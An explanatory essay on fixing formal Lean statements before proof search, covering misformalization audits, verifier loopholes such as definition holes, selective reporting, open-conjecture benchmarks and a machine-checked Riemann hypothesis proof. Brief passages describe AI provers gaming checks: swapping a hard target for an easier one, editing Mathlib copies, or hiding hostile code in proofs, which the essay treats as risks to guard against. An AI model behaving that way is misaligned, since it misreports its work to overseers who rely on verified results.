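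The evidence for the guide is weaker. The estimated long-run solve rate was 67.1 per cent with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it. This 1.6-point difference is only slightly above the 1.1 points below which Bailey and colleagues advise caution. They looked for bad problems in a long test run, then wrote instructions telling the guide to mark such problems down. The guide may therefore miss forms of degeneration that they did not see. They expect that a guide will have to learn too if self-play is to solve the hardest problems. The solver began as the small DeepSeek model that produced the false `apply?` proofs, so its accepted proofs particularly need an axiom audit.

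*CompassPlay* (2026) uses the same targets but replaces the guide's rating with a calculation. It compares how the solver would change if trained on a new conjecture with how it would change if trained on the verified proof of a target the solver has already proved. The conjecture gets a higher reward if the two changes point in the same direction. This ties the reward to a proof that Lean has checked, but the reward still measures similarity to problems the solver can already do, which may not be what an unsolved problem requires.

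### Definitions left for the generator to fill in

Sometimes the generator has to supply part of the target itself. A contest problem may ask for a number, or a challenge may ask whether a conjecture is true. The author then leaves a definition hole, a definition whose content is `sorry`, and the generator fills it in. Comparator's documentation gives a simple example:

```
def large : Nat := sorry
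theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

A submission that defines `large` as 38 and proves 37 < 38 passes. For the hole, Comparator checks that the name and type match and that the definition uses only permitted axioms. It does not compare the definition's content, because the challenge supplies none. This is safe here because the author wanted only a number above 37, and the theorem requires one.

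The documentation also shows how the same arrangement can go wrong. With shorter names, the challenge is:

```
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := sorry
```

The generator is meant to define `Answer` as `True` or `False` and prove that `Answer` is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. But the target leaves the definition open, so it only requires some proposition equivalent to the hypothesis. A submission can define `Answer` as `RiemannHypothesis`, and the theorem then states that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to itself, which has a one-line proof. Comparator accepts this proof even though it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true.

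Adding another theorem to the challenge would not solve this problem. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the axiom `propext` makes `RiemannHypothesis` and `True` equal, so no formal condition can accept one and reject the other. Requiring that `Answer` equal `True` or `False` doesn't help, because classical logic proves this for every proposition. The two differ only in how the submission writes the definition, so something outside the logic has to inspect it. The documentation says that a further verifier, possibly a person, must always check a filled hole.

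For a yes-or-no question, that verifier can be a simple program that accepts only the literal words `True` and `False`. The author can also remove the hole by fixing two statements, the conjecture and its negation, and accepting only a proof of one or the other.

Numerical answers need more judgement. In the 1990 Putnam problem mentioned earlier, the task is to count the pairs of subsets that satisfy a condition. A submission could define the answer as "the number of pairs that satisfy the condition" and prove the theorem immediately. A program can prevent this by accepting only a number written in digits. But the answer to many problems is a formula in terms of n, and people disagree about which formulas are acceptable. Axiom Math leaves this judgement out of verify_proof and says it may be a philosophical question that cannot be settled in Lean.

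A disproof of such a problem also has to rule out every possible answer. If the problem asks for a natural number x with x · x = 2, verify_proof requires a disproof to prove that x · x ≠ 2 for every natural number x, not just for x = 1.

### Choosing which problems to report

A developer can fix every statement properly and still mislead people by choosing which results to report. The choice doesn't make the proved theorems any less true, but people also use proofs as evidence of what a system can do, and for that purpose the failures matter as much as the successes. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of solving any given open problem and its developer tries 700, it will solve about seven. If the developer announces only those seven, readers can't work out how often the system succeeds.

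The developer should therefore fix the list of problems before the first attempt and report how many the system tried. Benchmarks of open conjectures, such as FrontierMath Erdős and OEIS Open, fix their lists in advance by design.

The budget matters just as much. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.999^k. This is 0.1 per cent for one attempt, 12 per cent for 128 and 96 per cent for 3,200, the number Dong and Ma allowed per problem on some of their benchmarks. Seed-Prover proved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but its budget varied between problems. A separate geometry program solved one in two seconds, while two others needed the setting that runs for days.

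Pooling several systems also increases the budget. In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models propose lemmas missing from Mathlib, then tested seven model configurations on the resulting 4,028 statements. No single configuration proved more than about 19 per cent of them. Together they proved 37 per cent, but that figure does not describe what any single configuration can do.

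Developers also need a rule for faulty problems. Li and colleagues proved 62 per cent of their 427 tasks, and random testing found counterexamples to another 47. Leaving those 47 out of the total would raise the success rate to about 70 per cent. Either figure is defensible, since nobody can prove a false statement, but a developer who chooses after seeing the results can pick the more flattering one. Before training, Bailey and colleagues drew 5,000 problems from a larger collection and removed the roughly one-third that a language model judged unprovable because of errors in their formal statements. Some of those judgements may have been wrong, but they could not have depended on which problems the solver later failed to solve.

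## Whether the fixed statement says what was meant

Comparator can show that a submission proves the statement in the challenge file, but no program can show that this statement is the one people meant, because the intended claim exists only in ordinary language. Someone could formalize the claim a second time and have Lean prove the two versions equivalent, but a person would still have to read one of them and judge whether it matches the intended claim.

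In his 1998 essay *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, the computer scientist Randy Pollack distinguishes two questions. The first is whether a formal object is a derivation in a given logic, a formal question that a small independent program can answer. The second is whether the derived statement means what its author claims, which is an informal question. Machine checking still saves the reader a great deal of work, because a person has to judge only the statement and its definitions, however long the proof is.

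The statement the reader sees must also match the one the system checked. In *Pollack-Inconsistency* (2012), Freek Wiedijk pointed out that a sound proof assistant can print a true theorem so that it reads as false. This happens in Rute's file with the redefined plus sign, where Lean displays a theorem about multiplication as 1 + 0 = 0. Wiedijk proposed that a system should be able to read back any formula it prints and get the same formula. He gave examples of several proof assistants that failed this test and argued that a small change to their printing code would fix this.

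### Three small misformalizations

Google DeepMind maintains an open library called Formal Conjectures, which has 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the library, prints a number of mistakes that contributors have since corrected. One was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

```
def HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
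  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

`HasOddCoeffs f` is false for every polynomial f, even x² + 3x + 5, which should qualify. Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for each power of x, and the coefficients above the degree are 0, which is even. A generator could therefore derive any conclusion, even 1 = 2, from the assumption that `HasOddCoeffs f` is true for some polynomial f. The corrected definition covers only powers up to the degree.

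Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions for operations that have no ordinary answer. Subtraction of natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative, and division by zero also gives 0. Lean accepts both of these theorems:

```
theorem a : ∃ n : ℕ, n ≠ 5 ∧ n - 5 = 0 := ⟨3, by decide⟩
theorem b : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

On paper both statements are false, since only 5 solves n − 5 = 0 and no number has 0 as its reciprocal. The same conventions can also make a true claim false. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, recover an unknown number θ from a measurement y = φθ by computing y/φ. If φ is 0, Lean evaluates y/φ as 0 whatever θ is, so the theorem is false without the assumption that φ is not 0.

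Overlooking a single value can change what a definition means. Formal Conjectures once defined a group as having polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, at most C · nᵈ elements are products of n or fewer generators, for every natural number n. In Lean the natural numbers include 0. At n = 0 there is one such element, the identity, but C · 0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. The definition therefore forced d to be 0, which makes the bound a constant, so only finite groups satisfied it. Mikhail Gromov's theorem says that every finitely generated group of polynomial growth has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index. With the faulty definition it would have had a one-line proof, because in a finite group the subgroup containing only the identity is nilpotent and has finite index. The contributors fixed the definition by requiring n > 0.

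Quantifiers cause trouble when they appear in the wrong order:

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ m : ℕ, n < m
∃ m : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, n < m
```

The first line means that every number has a larger one, and the second that some number is larger than all numbers, including itself. A similar slip affected Erdős problem 274, the question of whether some group can be split into two or more cosets (shifted copies of subgroups), all of different sizes. The formal version put "for every group" in front of the whole question. "Yes" then meant that every group with more than one element has such a splitting, which is false for the group with two elements, and "no" meant that no group has one. A mathematician who found a single example would have solved Erdős's problem but could not have proved either answer in Lean.

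### How often audits find errors

The 488-problem benchmark miniF2F has been a standard test of theorem provers for years. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked every problem by hand and found that the formal and informal versions of more than half didn't match. Sixteen formal statements were unprovable because of errors such as a missing bracket or the wrong library function. Many others were easier than the original problems because they left out part of the goal, added a helpful assumption, or covered only non-negative numbers when the problem was about all real numbers.

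Two later audits cover research mathematics. Google DeepMind's team reviewed a frozen set of 100 statements from Formal Conjectures after its release. A group mostly at Imperial College London wrote AnnalsChallenge, which consists of the main theorems of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians with Lean experience wrote these statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. The group then had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, audit every file, and checked the models' findings themselves.

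| Collection | Statements audited | Errors found | Corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 | Over 300 statements needed changes | Yes, in two new versions |
| Formal Conjectures (frozen set) | 100 | At least 14 unfaithful | Only in later versions |
| AnnalsChallenge | 50 | 11 with mistakes in the formalisation | Yes, before release |

These rates are not directly comparable. The miniF2F audit counted simplifications, such as a statement that includes the answer a contestant would have had to find. Of the 14 unfaithful statements in the Formal Conjectures set, seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than the intended claim. The set contains no open problems, and half of its statements are textbook results or simple tests. The rate for open problems could well be higher, because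 nobody has a proof to test the statement against.

For the whole library, *Formal Conjectures* counts 291 corrected misformalizations, while Browning and colleagues count 511 merged fixes by 2 October 2026. The two papers probably define a fix differently. Neither figure measures how many errors remain.

Errors that make a statement easier inflate the scores of AI systems. Ospanov and colleagues had one model translate the informal problems into Lean and another prove the translated statements. The best pair on the original miniF2F test set scored 77.5 per cent when every verified proof counted, but 49.2 per cent when proofs of oversimplified problems did not. On the corrected version that stays closest to the original, the scores were 74.2 and 69.7 per cent.

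Most of the 291 errors arose in translating informal statements into Lean. In 140 cases the contributor misrepresented a clear informal statement, for instance by dropping a hypothesis. In 103 the contributor misunderstood how Lean treats a type or an operation, and another nine were syntax mistakes. One misplaced bracket changed the question from whether the values f(n)/n have an infinite upper limit to whether f(n)/n is itself infinite for infinitely many n, which it never is.

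In the remaining 39 cases, about 13 per cent, the source had left something out or made a mistake. Even good journals print theorems that are false as written. The AnnalsChallenge audit found that seven of the 50 papers had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of them gives an upper bound on a positive quantity that contains the factor log ℓ, but does not exclude ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails. A literal translation of such a theorem cannot be proved, so Browning and colleagues formalised what the author presumably meant and wrote to the author when they could not tell.

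### Erdős problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, often in passing and sometimes in several versions. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website and, according to Quanta Magazine, has had to work out the most sensible version of the ambiguous ones. A disagreement about one Erdős problem in November 2025 shows that a correct proof of a carefully fixed statement can leave the intended question open.

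Problem 124 starts from different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, such that

```
1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1
```

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of a given dᵢ at most once. Boris Alexeev gave the statement from Formal Conjectures to Aristotle, a theorem prover made by the AI company Harmonic, and it produced a proof in Lean within hours.

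The difficulty depends on whether the powers include d⁰ = 1. If they do, a known result, Brown's criterion, solves the problem. It applies to a list of whole numbers in increasing order that begins with 1. If each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of the entries before it, every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list, each used at most once. The powers of all the dᵢ, combined into one list, meet this condition. For any entry x, the formula for a geometric series shows that the powers of dᵢ below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(dᵢ − 1), and adding these amounts for all the dᵢ gives at least x − 1.

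The problem is much harder if the powers start at d¹ instead. The formula then guarantees only (x − dᵢ)/(dᵢ − 1) for each dᵢ, and the total can fall short. For 3, 4 and 7, the criterion fails at the first term, which is now 3. The dᵢ must also have no common factor, since sums of multiples of 3, for example, are always multiples of 3.

In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. The omission made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, which nobody had noticed until Aristotle found the proof. Tao described the result as a solution to a weaker version of the problem. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Alexeev had called his formal statement faithful, and even stronger than the conjecture on Bloom's website.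 Bloom took a position between the two, writing on Lean Zulip that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked that question in at least one source.

All three could be right, because they agreed on what Aristotle had proved and disagreed about which question should be called "problem 124". The Lean file now contains two theorems. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* credits the one that allows exponent 0 to Alexeev and Aristotle and states the version with higher exponents separately. The Lean code and the website agreed with each other, so finding the ambiguity required comparing Erdős's papers with one another.

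### Ways to check a statement

Expert review is the usual safeguard. *FrontierMath Erdős* took 50 of its 68 conjectures from Formal Conjectures, and a program translated the rest. One of the benchmark's authors checked that each translation represented the original problem and chose the most representative version where Formal Conjectures offered several. Review removes many errors, but more than one in five of the 50 AnnalsChallenge statements still contained a mistake after specialists had written and reviewed them.

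Reviewers have less to examine if a statement uses only definitions from an established library, such as Lean's Mathlib. People have already proved many theorems about Mathlib's definitions, and a wrong definition would probably have made some of those proofs fail. Mathlib also includes statements of a few famous conjectures, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and its maintainers have vetted those statements. If a theorem's statement isn't in Mathlib, a Lean expert should confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, according to the Lean community guide.

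Someone can still misstate a problem by misreading a library definition. An early version of Erdős problem 274 used Mathlib's general notion of a partition. For subgroups, that notion requires the parts to generate the group together, which is a weaker condition than covering every element. Mathlib also lacks the definitions needed in many subjects. Browning and colleagues rated the 207 *Annals* papers published between 2020 and mid-2026 by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean. Only 40 got the easiest rating, for theorems whose definitions are all in Mathlib already.

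Whoever writes a new definition should test it by proving simple facts that ought to follow from it, just as a programmer runs a function on inputs with known results. For the definition of `even` used earlier, two good tests are that 4 is even and that 3 is not. The doctored version with rational numbers passes the first and fails the second. The faulty definition of odd coefficients would have failed a simpler test, finding one polynomial that satisfies it. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are tests or supporting lemmas of this kind, and nearly all of them have proofs. In the discussion that Rute opened about standards for unsolved problems, Joseph Myers distinguished having enough lemmas to trust a definition from having enough to use it conveniently in a large proof.

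The same kind of test can apply to a whole theorem if mathematicians already know some of its consequences or equivalent forms. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland checked that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis also yields equivalent statements. If someone else wrote the equivalent form, deriving it is strong evidence that the fixed statement says what was meant, because a statement that was accidentally too weak would not normally imply it.

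Trying to prove the negation exposes statements that are accidentally false. DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof and other provers on the library to look for proofs and disproofs, and most of the results reveal misformalizations. A surprisingly short proof of an open problem is as suspicious as a disproof. The AI models that audited AnnalsChallenge had instructions to test special cases and look for easy proofs or disproofs. In software verification, *Vero* (2026) accepts a formal proof that no program can satisfy a specification as evidence that the benchmark is wrong.

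Failing to disprove a statement is only weak evidence that it matches what was intended. AlphaProof found no disproofs on the frozen set of 100 statements, although the later audit classified four of the statements as unprovable. Disproofs also cannot reveal a statement that is true but weaker than intended.

Two people can also formalise the same claim independently and then try to prove their versions equivalent. If one of them forgot a hypothesis or misplaced a quantifier, the proof should fail and show where the versions differ. Formal Conjectures encourages alternative versions of a problem but does not measure how many errors this catches. The method doubles the work of translation, and proving equivalence may take longer still. It misses any error that both people make, such as forgetting that subtraction stops at 0 or relying on the same flawed paper.

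### Translating the statement back

Back-translation takes less work. A language model turns the formal statement into ordinary language without seeing the original, and a model then judges whether the result agrees with the original. Ospanov and colleagues compared one such judge with human reviewers on translations of the miniF2F test set. The translating model, Herald, could make up to 128 attempts at each problem. The judge rated 97.5 per cent of the final translations as correct, and the humans 62.7 per cent. With a stronger translator, Kimina, the figures were 98.4 and 90.6 per cent.

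When each translator had only one attempt, the judge approved fewer statements than the humans did (49.6 against 55.3 per cent for Herald, and 58.6 against 88.1 per cent for Kimina). It rejected some correct statements and accepted some wrong ones. With 128 attempts, a translator could pass if the judge accepted just one wrong statement, so the judge's approval became less informative as the number of attempts grew.

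*Fyan* (2026) tested a stricter audit by a model on 300 statements that other people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their source text. The audit missed 46 inconsistent statements, in each case because it detected a difference but classified it as a harmless conversion. The project also rechecked the labels, counting a formal statement as consistent only if it restated the text with no changes beyond those a reader sees at a glance. By this rule, 56 of the 150 statements labelled consistent were not. Error rates depend on what counts as the same statement, so audits should be reported with the rule they used.

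### When the generator writes the statement

In February 2026 mathematicians were about to publish their solutions to First Proof, a set of ten research problems meant to challenge AI systems. Tao expected many claimed proofs and warned that a Lean certificate could be unsatisfactory or even worthless if an AI system had produced it without supervision from a Lean expert. His concerns included extra axioms, malicious metaprograms, and subtle errors in the formal statement that let someone prove the claim "on a technicality". He called such errors a particular risk if an AI system had also written the statement. In Rute's discussion, Alexeev called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

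Most checks work because two parties are unlikely to make the same error, and a generator that writes both the statement and the proof leaves only one party. This risk does not depend on whether AI systems translate statements worse than people do. By 2026 most new contributions to Formal Conjectures involved AI tools, while the experts behind AnnalsChallenge made many mistakes translating by hand.

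If the generator misunderstands the problem, a second formalisation by the same model will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and the model's back-translation may restore the intended wording instead of describing the actual code. If the model writes its own tests, it can prove that 4 and 10 are even without checking that 3 is not. Trying to disprove the statement won't reveal that it is too easy, because a statement that is too easy is still true.

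Expert review still works, since an expert can judge a statement regardless of who or what wrote it. But the expert may have to read many unfamiliar definitions, and may trust the fluent comment above the theorem more than the code beneath it. Restricting the generator to Mathlib's definitions makes the review easier, as does having another person or an unrelated model write tests before the proof search begins. The audit of AnnalsChallenge suggests that models can be very useful in this role. The models found errors that the specialists had missed. The specialists, who had reputations to protect and nothing to gain from an easy theorem, decided which findings were real.

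### Changing a fixed statement

Some fixed statements will turn out to be wrong, so a project needs a rule for changing them. The generator should be allowed to report an error, ideally with a formal disproof as evidence, but someone else must decide on the correct statement. Otherwise a generator that cannot prove a target could flag it as faulty and replace it with an easier one. For AnnalsChallenge, the auditing models put their suggested changes on a separate branch of the project, where the mathematicians reviewed them.

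Formal Conjectures maintains a library and also publishes numbered snapshots of it. Contributors can correct the library at any time, subject to human review, but published snapshots don't change. Corrections go into the next numbered version, and the frozen sets keep the same problems across versions. Anyone reporting a score therefore has to name both the set and the version. No system can score above 96 per cent on the first version of the 100-statement set because of the four unprovable statements, but this limit is the same for every system.

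An old proof still proves the old statement. If the old statement implies the new one, a short proof connecting the two is enough to settle the new one. If the new statement is stronger, the generator has to supply what is missing or start again. The Formal Conjectures version of Erdős problem 124 originally included an unintended hypothesis. Removing it made the theorem stronger, but Aristotle's proof had never used that hypothesis and carried over unchanged.

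Moving a project to a newer version of Mathlib can change what a fixed statement means, even if nobody edits the statement, because a definition it uses may have changed. Someone should then review the statements again or prove that the old and new versions are equivalent.

### Does fixing a statement early only freeze its errors?

People understand a problem least before anyone has tried to prove it, so an early statement may well contain errors that a later one would avoid. Mejari and colleagues give an example from engineering, a standard textbook lemma about recovering random noise from a filtered signal. When they formalised its proof, they found that swapping the order of an infinite double sum required a condition the textbook had not stated. Under the book's assumptions, the lemma holds with probability 1 but not for every possible sequence of noise values. Translating only the statement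 would probably have preserved the error.

Errors in the fixed statements also distort which problems get solved, so a small error rate across a collection can mean a large error rate among the first successes. Suppose that three out of 100 statements of open problems have a flaw that makes them easy, and that a prover can settle one in 100 of the sound ones. It will report about four solutions, three of them to flawed statements. Tao similarly described problems with a technical flaw in their description as a new kind of low-hanging fruit for automated tools when discussing Erdős problem 124. Because of this risk, the maintainers of Formal Conjectures inspect the statement by hand whenever someone settles an open conjecture.

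Waiting until the proof exists would not remove these errors. Whoever writes the statement then can still forget that subtraction stops at 0, and can also adjust the statement to fit the proof. If the statement is fixed early, reviewers can compare it with the informal claim before they know which version would be convenient, and a correction leaves a record of what changed. A project can also allow a trial period, using early proof attempts to improve the statements before fixing them for the attempts that count. *Vero* had AI agents look for faulty specifications while the benchmark was still under construction.

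## Open problems checked against fixed statements in 2026

By the summer of 2026, libraries of formal statements were large enough for researchers to test AI systems on open problems that others had already stated in Lean. The research institute Epoch AI published two such evaluations, *OEIS Open* in August and *FrontierMath Erdős* in September. A machine-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis's formal statement had been in Mathlib for well over a year.

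### Two lists of open conjectures

An evaluation on open problems has no answer key. Two other benchmarks, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, therefore use problems whose solution is an object that a program can test, such as a graph or a polynomial. But most open problems require a proof of a general statement, and the test programs can be wrong. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. In the two newer evaluations, a model must instead prove either a fixed Lean statement or its negation.

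The conjectures in *OEIS Open* come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database whose contributors also record conjectures. For an earlier project at Google DeepMind, George Tsoukalas and colleagues collected 2,649 of these conjectures. They had the company's Gemini model pick 500 that were neither trivial nor famous, and a Gemini-based agent wrote them in Lean. Technical problems ruled out eight, leaving 492.

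One of the open problems concerns the remainders that 1², 2², …, n² leave on division by n. For n = 5 these are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10. The conjecture, from 2025, is that the sum never exceeds (n² − 1)/2 rounded down, which is 12 for n = 5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 proved it in a run that cost $86. Another conjecture, which the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed in 2013, is false, because n = 550,172 is a counterexample.

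Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI gave each model one attempt at each of the 492 conjectures, with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 per cent, GPT-5.5 26 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 per cent. DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Nexus, had resolved 9 per cent at a similar cost per solution. Adamczewski also tested models on a random subset of 100 conjectures with a budget of $200 for each. Claude Fable 5 resolved the most, at 44 per cent, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 43 per cent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved the fewest, at 29 per cent. Giving the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference to the results. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures resolved by roughly ten percentage points.

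These rates are weak evidence about problems that mathematicians have struggled with. For 47 per cent of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no references or links, and Sun alone proposed 37 per cent of the list.

Adamczewski used DeepMind's statements without reviewing them again and thinks that some probably misstate the original conjecture. He found a few defective ones by accident. The official scores relied on SafeVerify, and as a cross-check he ran all of Opus 4.8's submissions through Comparator. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. Together these changes lowered the count from 147 to 144. The comparison finds only defects that the two tools treat differently, so it would miss a statement that is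 just easier than the original conjecture.

Human reviewers found no misformalizations in any of the 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus resolved, but their review did not cover the hundred or more that only Opus 4.8 resolved. Faulty statements should help all models about equally, so they probably don't distort the ranking much, though they may make the absolute success rates somewhat too high.

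Thomas Bloom selected 68 conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős* from the 652 open problems on his website. He required that a human who settled any of them could publish the result in a high-level journal. He had previously criticised using the whole website as a benchmark because many of the Erdős problems that AI systems had solved were obscure and needed small changes to known techniques.

| | OEIS Open | FrontierMath Erdős |
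|---|---|---|
| Conjectures | 492, with a subset of 100 | 68 |
| Who wrote the Lean statements | A Gemini-based agent | Contributors to Formal Conjectures (50), a program with Bloom's review (18) |
| Budget per attempt | $50, or $200 on the subset | $300 |
| Time limit per attempt | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
| Best score | 30% (44% on the subset) | 3% |

Both evaluations use the separate containers described earlier because the model may try to cheat, for example by editing its copy of Mathlib or hiding hostile code in its proof. The evaluators still have to trust the kernel, the checker and the isolation between containers.

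Only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved any of the 68 conjectures. It proved Erdős problem 126 for $247 and disproved problem 74 for $218. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that result because its recalculated cost was $405. The software had originally charged Astra at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, about half the real ones, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices.

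Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is about sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. The problem is to find how small the largest number, N, can be. Powers of 2 give N = 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is half of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had found sets with N at about 0.22 · 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that N can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some large set has N below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof doesn't establish how large the set has to be. A benchmark that requires a checkable object could not have graded this solution, since no single set refutes the conjecture.

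In further runs with larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. All six attempts at problem 74 succeeded, while 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures all failed.

None of these results needed a correction for a faulty statement. Bloom has also studied the solutions and written informal accounts of them, which is a useful safeguard because a proof that exploits an error in the statement usually contains little mathematics.

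In an earlier experiment, correct answers to formal statements did not always settle the original problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their agent on 353 statements of Erdős problems from Formal Conjectures, and it resolved nine statements from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven problems as unambiguously settled. Two are still open because the agent resolved only some parts or a variant. The answer to the seventh, problem 741, depends on what "density" means. The exact density of a set is the limit of its share of the numbers up to N as N grows, if that limit exists. The upper density is the largest value that the share keeps coming arbitrarily close to as N grows. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density.

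### A proof that its discoverer could not fully explain

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean files for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his personal website. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how he found it. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers, using a technique from calculus that does not work for the whole numbers themselves. Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

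Alpöge published no human-readable proof. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that his own account of Claude's part "might make zero sense". He could not defend every step to a sceptical colleague, as mathematicians normally would, so he referred doubters to the Lean code. HeadTopics reports that the code is 17,374,215 lines long and that serious work began on 6 October.

### The statement, clause by clause

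Alpöge did not write the statement he proved. It is Mathlib's own definition, which Sutherland reproduces. In a slightly simpler notation with the same meaning, it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The arrows mean "implies", so the three conditions before the last arrow are assumptions about the number s.

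- `∀ s : ℂ` makes this a claim about every complex number s.
- `riemannZeta s = 0` restricts it to the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. If the real part of s is greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and there is exactly one way to extend it to a differentiable function of all complex numbers except 1.
- `¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)` leaves out −2, −4, −6 and so on, where mathematicians have long known that the function is zero. Since k starts at 0, k + 1 runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on.
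- `s ≠ 1` leaves out the number 1. The zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input. If it happened to return 0, then s = 1 would be a counterexample, since its real part is 1.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of s is one half. Because `s.re` is a real number, Lean reads `1 / 2` as a real number too. For natural numbers, `1 / 2` would be 0.

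Every assumption makes the theorem weaker, so a reader has to confirm that these leave out only the known zeros and the number 1.

The only specialised term in the definition is `riemannZeta`. Mathlib contains proofs that this function agrees with the sum above and is differentiable everywhere except at 1, and these two facts determine it. Loeffler and Stoll also report a Mathlib proof of Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes. That proof further tests the same theory.

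Few famous problems are this easy to state in Lean. The Hodge conjecture is another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Xena, a proposed formal statement of the conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

### The first day of checking

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began testing the files on the day of the release. By 22:05 UTC, Sutherland had posted these results:

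| Check | Status on the first evening |
|---|---|
| Compilation with Lean 4.33.1 | All 175,187 modules (Lean files) compiled without errors |
| Axiom audit of the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Replay of each module in Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
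| con-leche's comparison with the challenge | All five theorems matched |
| lean4lean on each compiled module | All accepted |
| Lean's kernel on the exported proof | Still running |
| Comparator from start to finish | Statements and axioms passed in one run, kernels still running |

The five theorems are the Riemann hypothesis, the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, and three others. Number theorists use Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, to study primes in sequences like the one above.

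The exported proof has nearly 1.5 million declarations and takes up 62 gigabytes. Anyone can download and check it without compiling Alpöge's code. Comparator needs about 100 gigabytes of memory for this, and con-leche about 50. Lean's own kernels were slow because they use only one thread.

A few tools could not give a verdict at first. Lean4lean reached its step limit in five modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean 4.36.0 gave no verdict on the proof because they don't support one of its inductive types, so the con-leche run in the table used a newer version that does. The copy of lean4lean in the same release could not read the older core library, so Sutherland built a copy of lean4lean with Lean 4.33.1. No checker had found a faulty step, so these failures don't count against the proof.

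The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result at 13:55 UTC the next day, about 21 hours after Sutherland's compilation finished. They applied four criteria that Kevin Buzzard had published on his blog on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release. Buzzard did not yet know of this proof, so nobody could have chosen the criteria to suit it. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* summarises them as four questions: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

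The joint statement also resolved the questions still open on Sutherland's page. By then, Lean's official kernel and con-ron had both accepted the exported proof, and Comparator had confirmed that the statement it proved matched Mathlib's.

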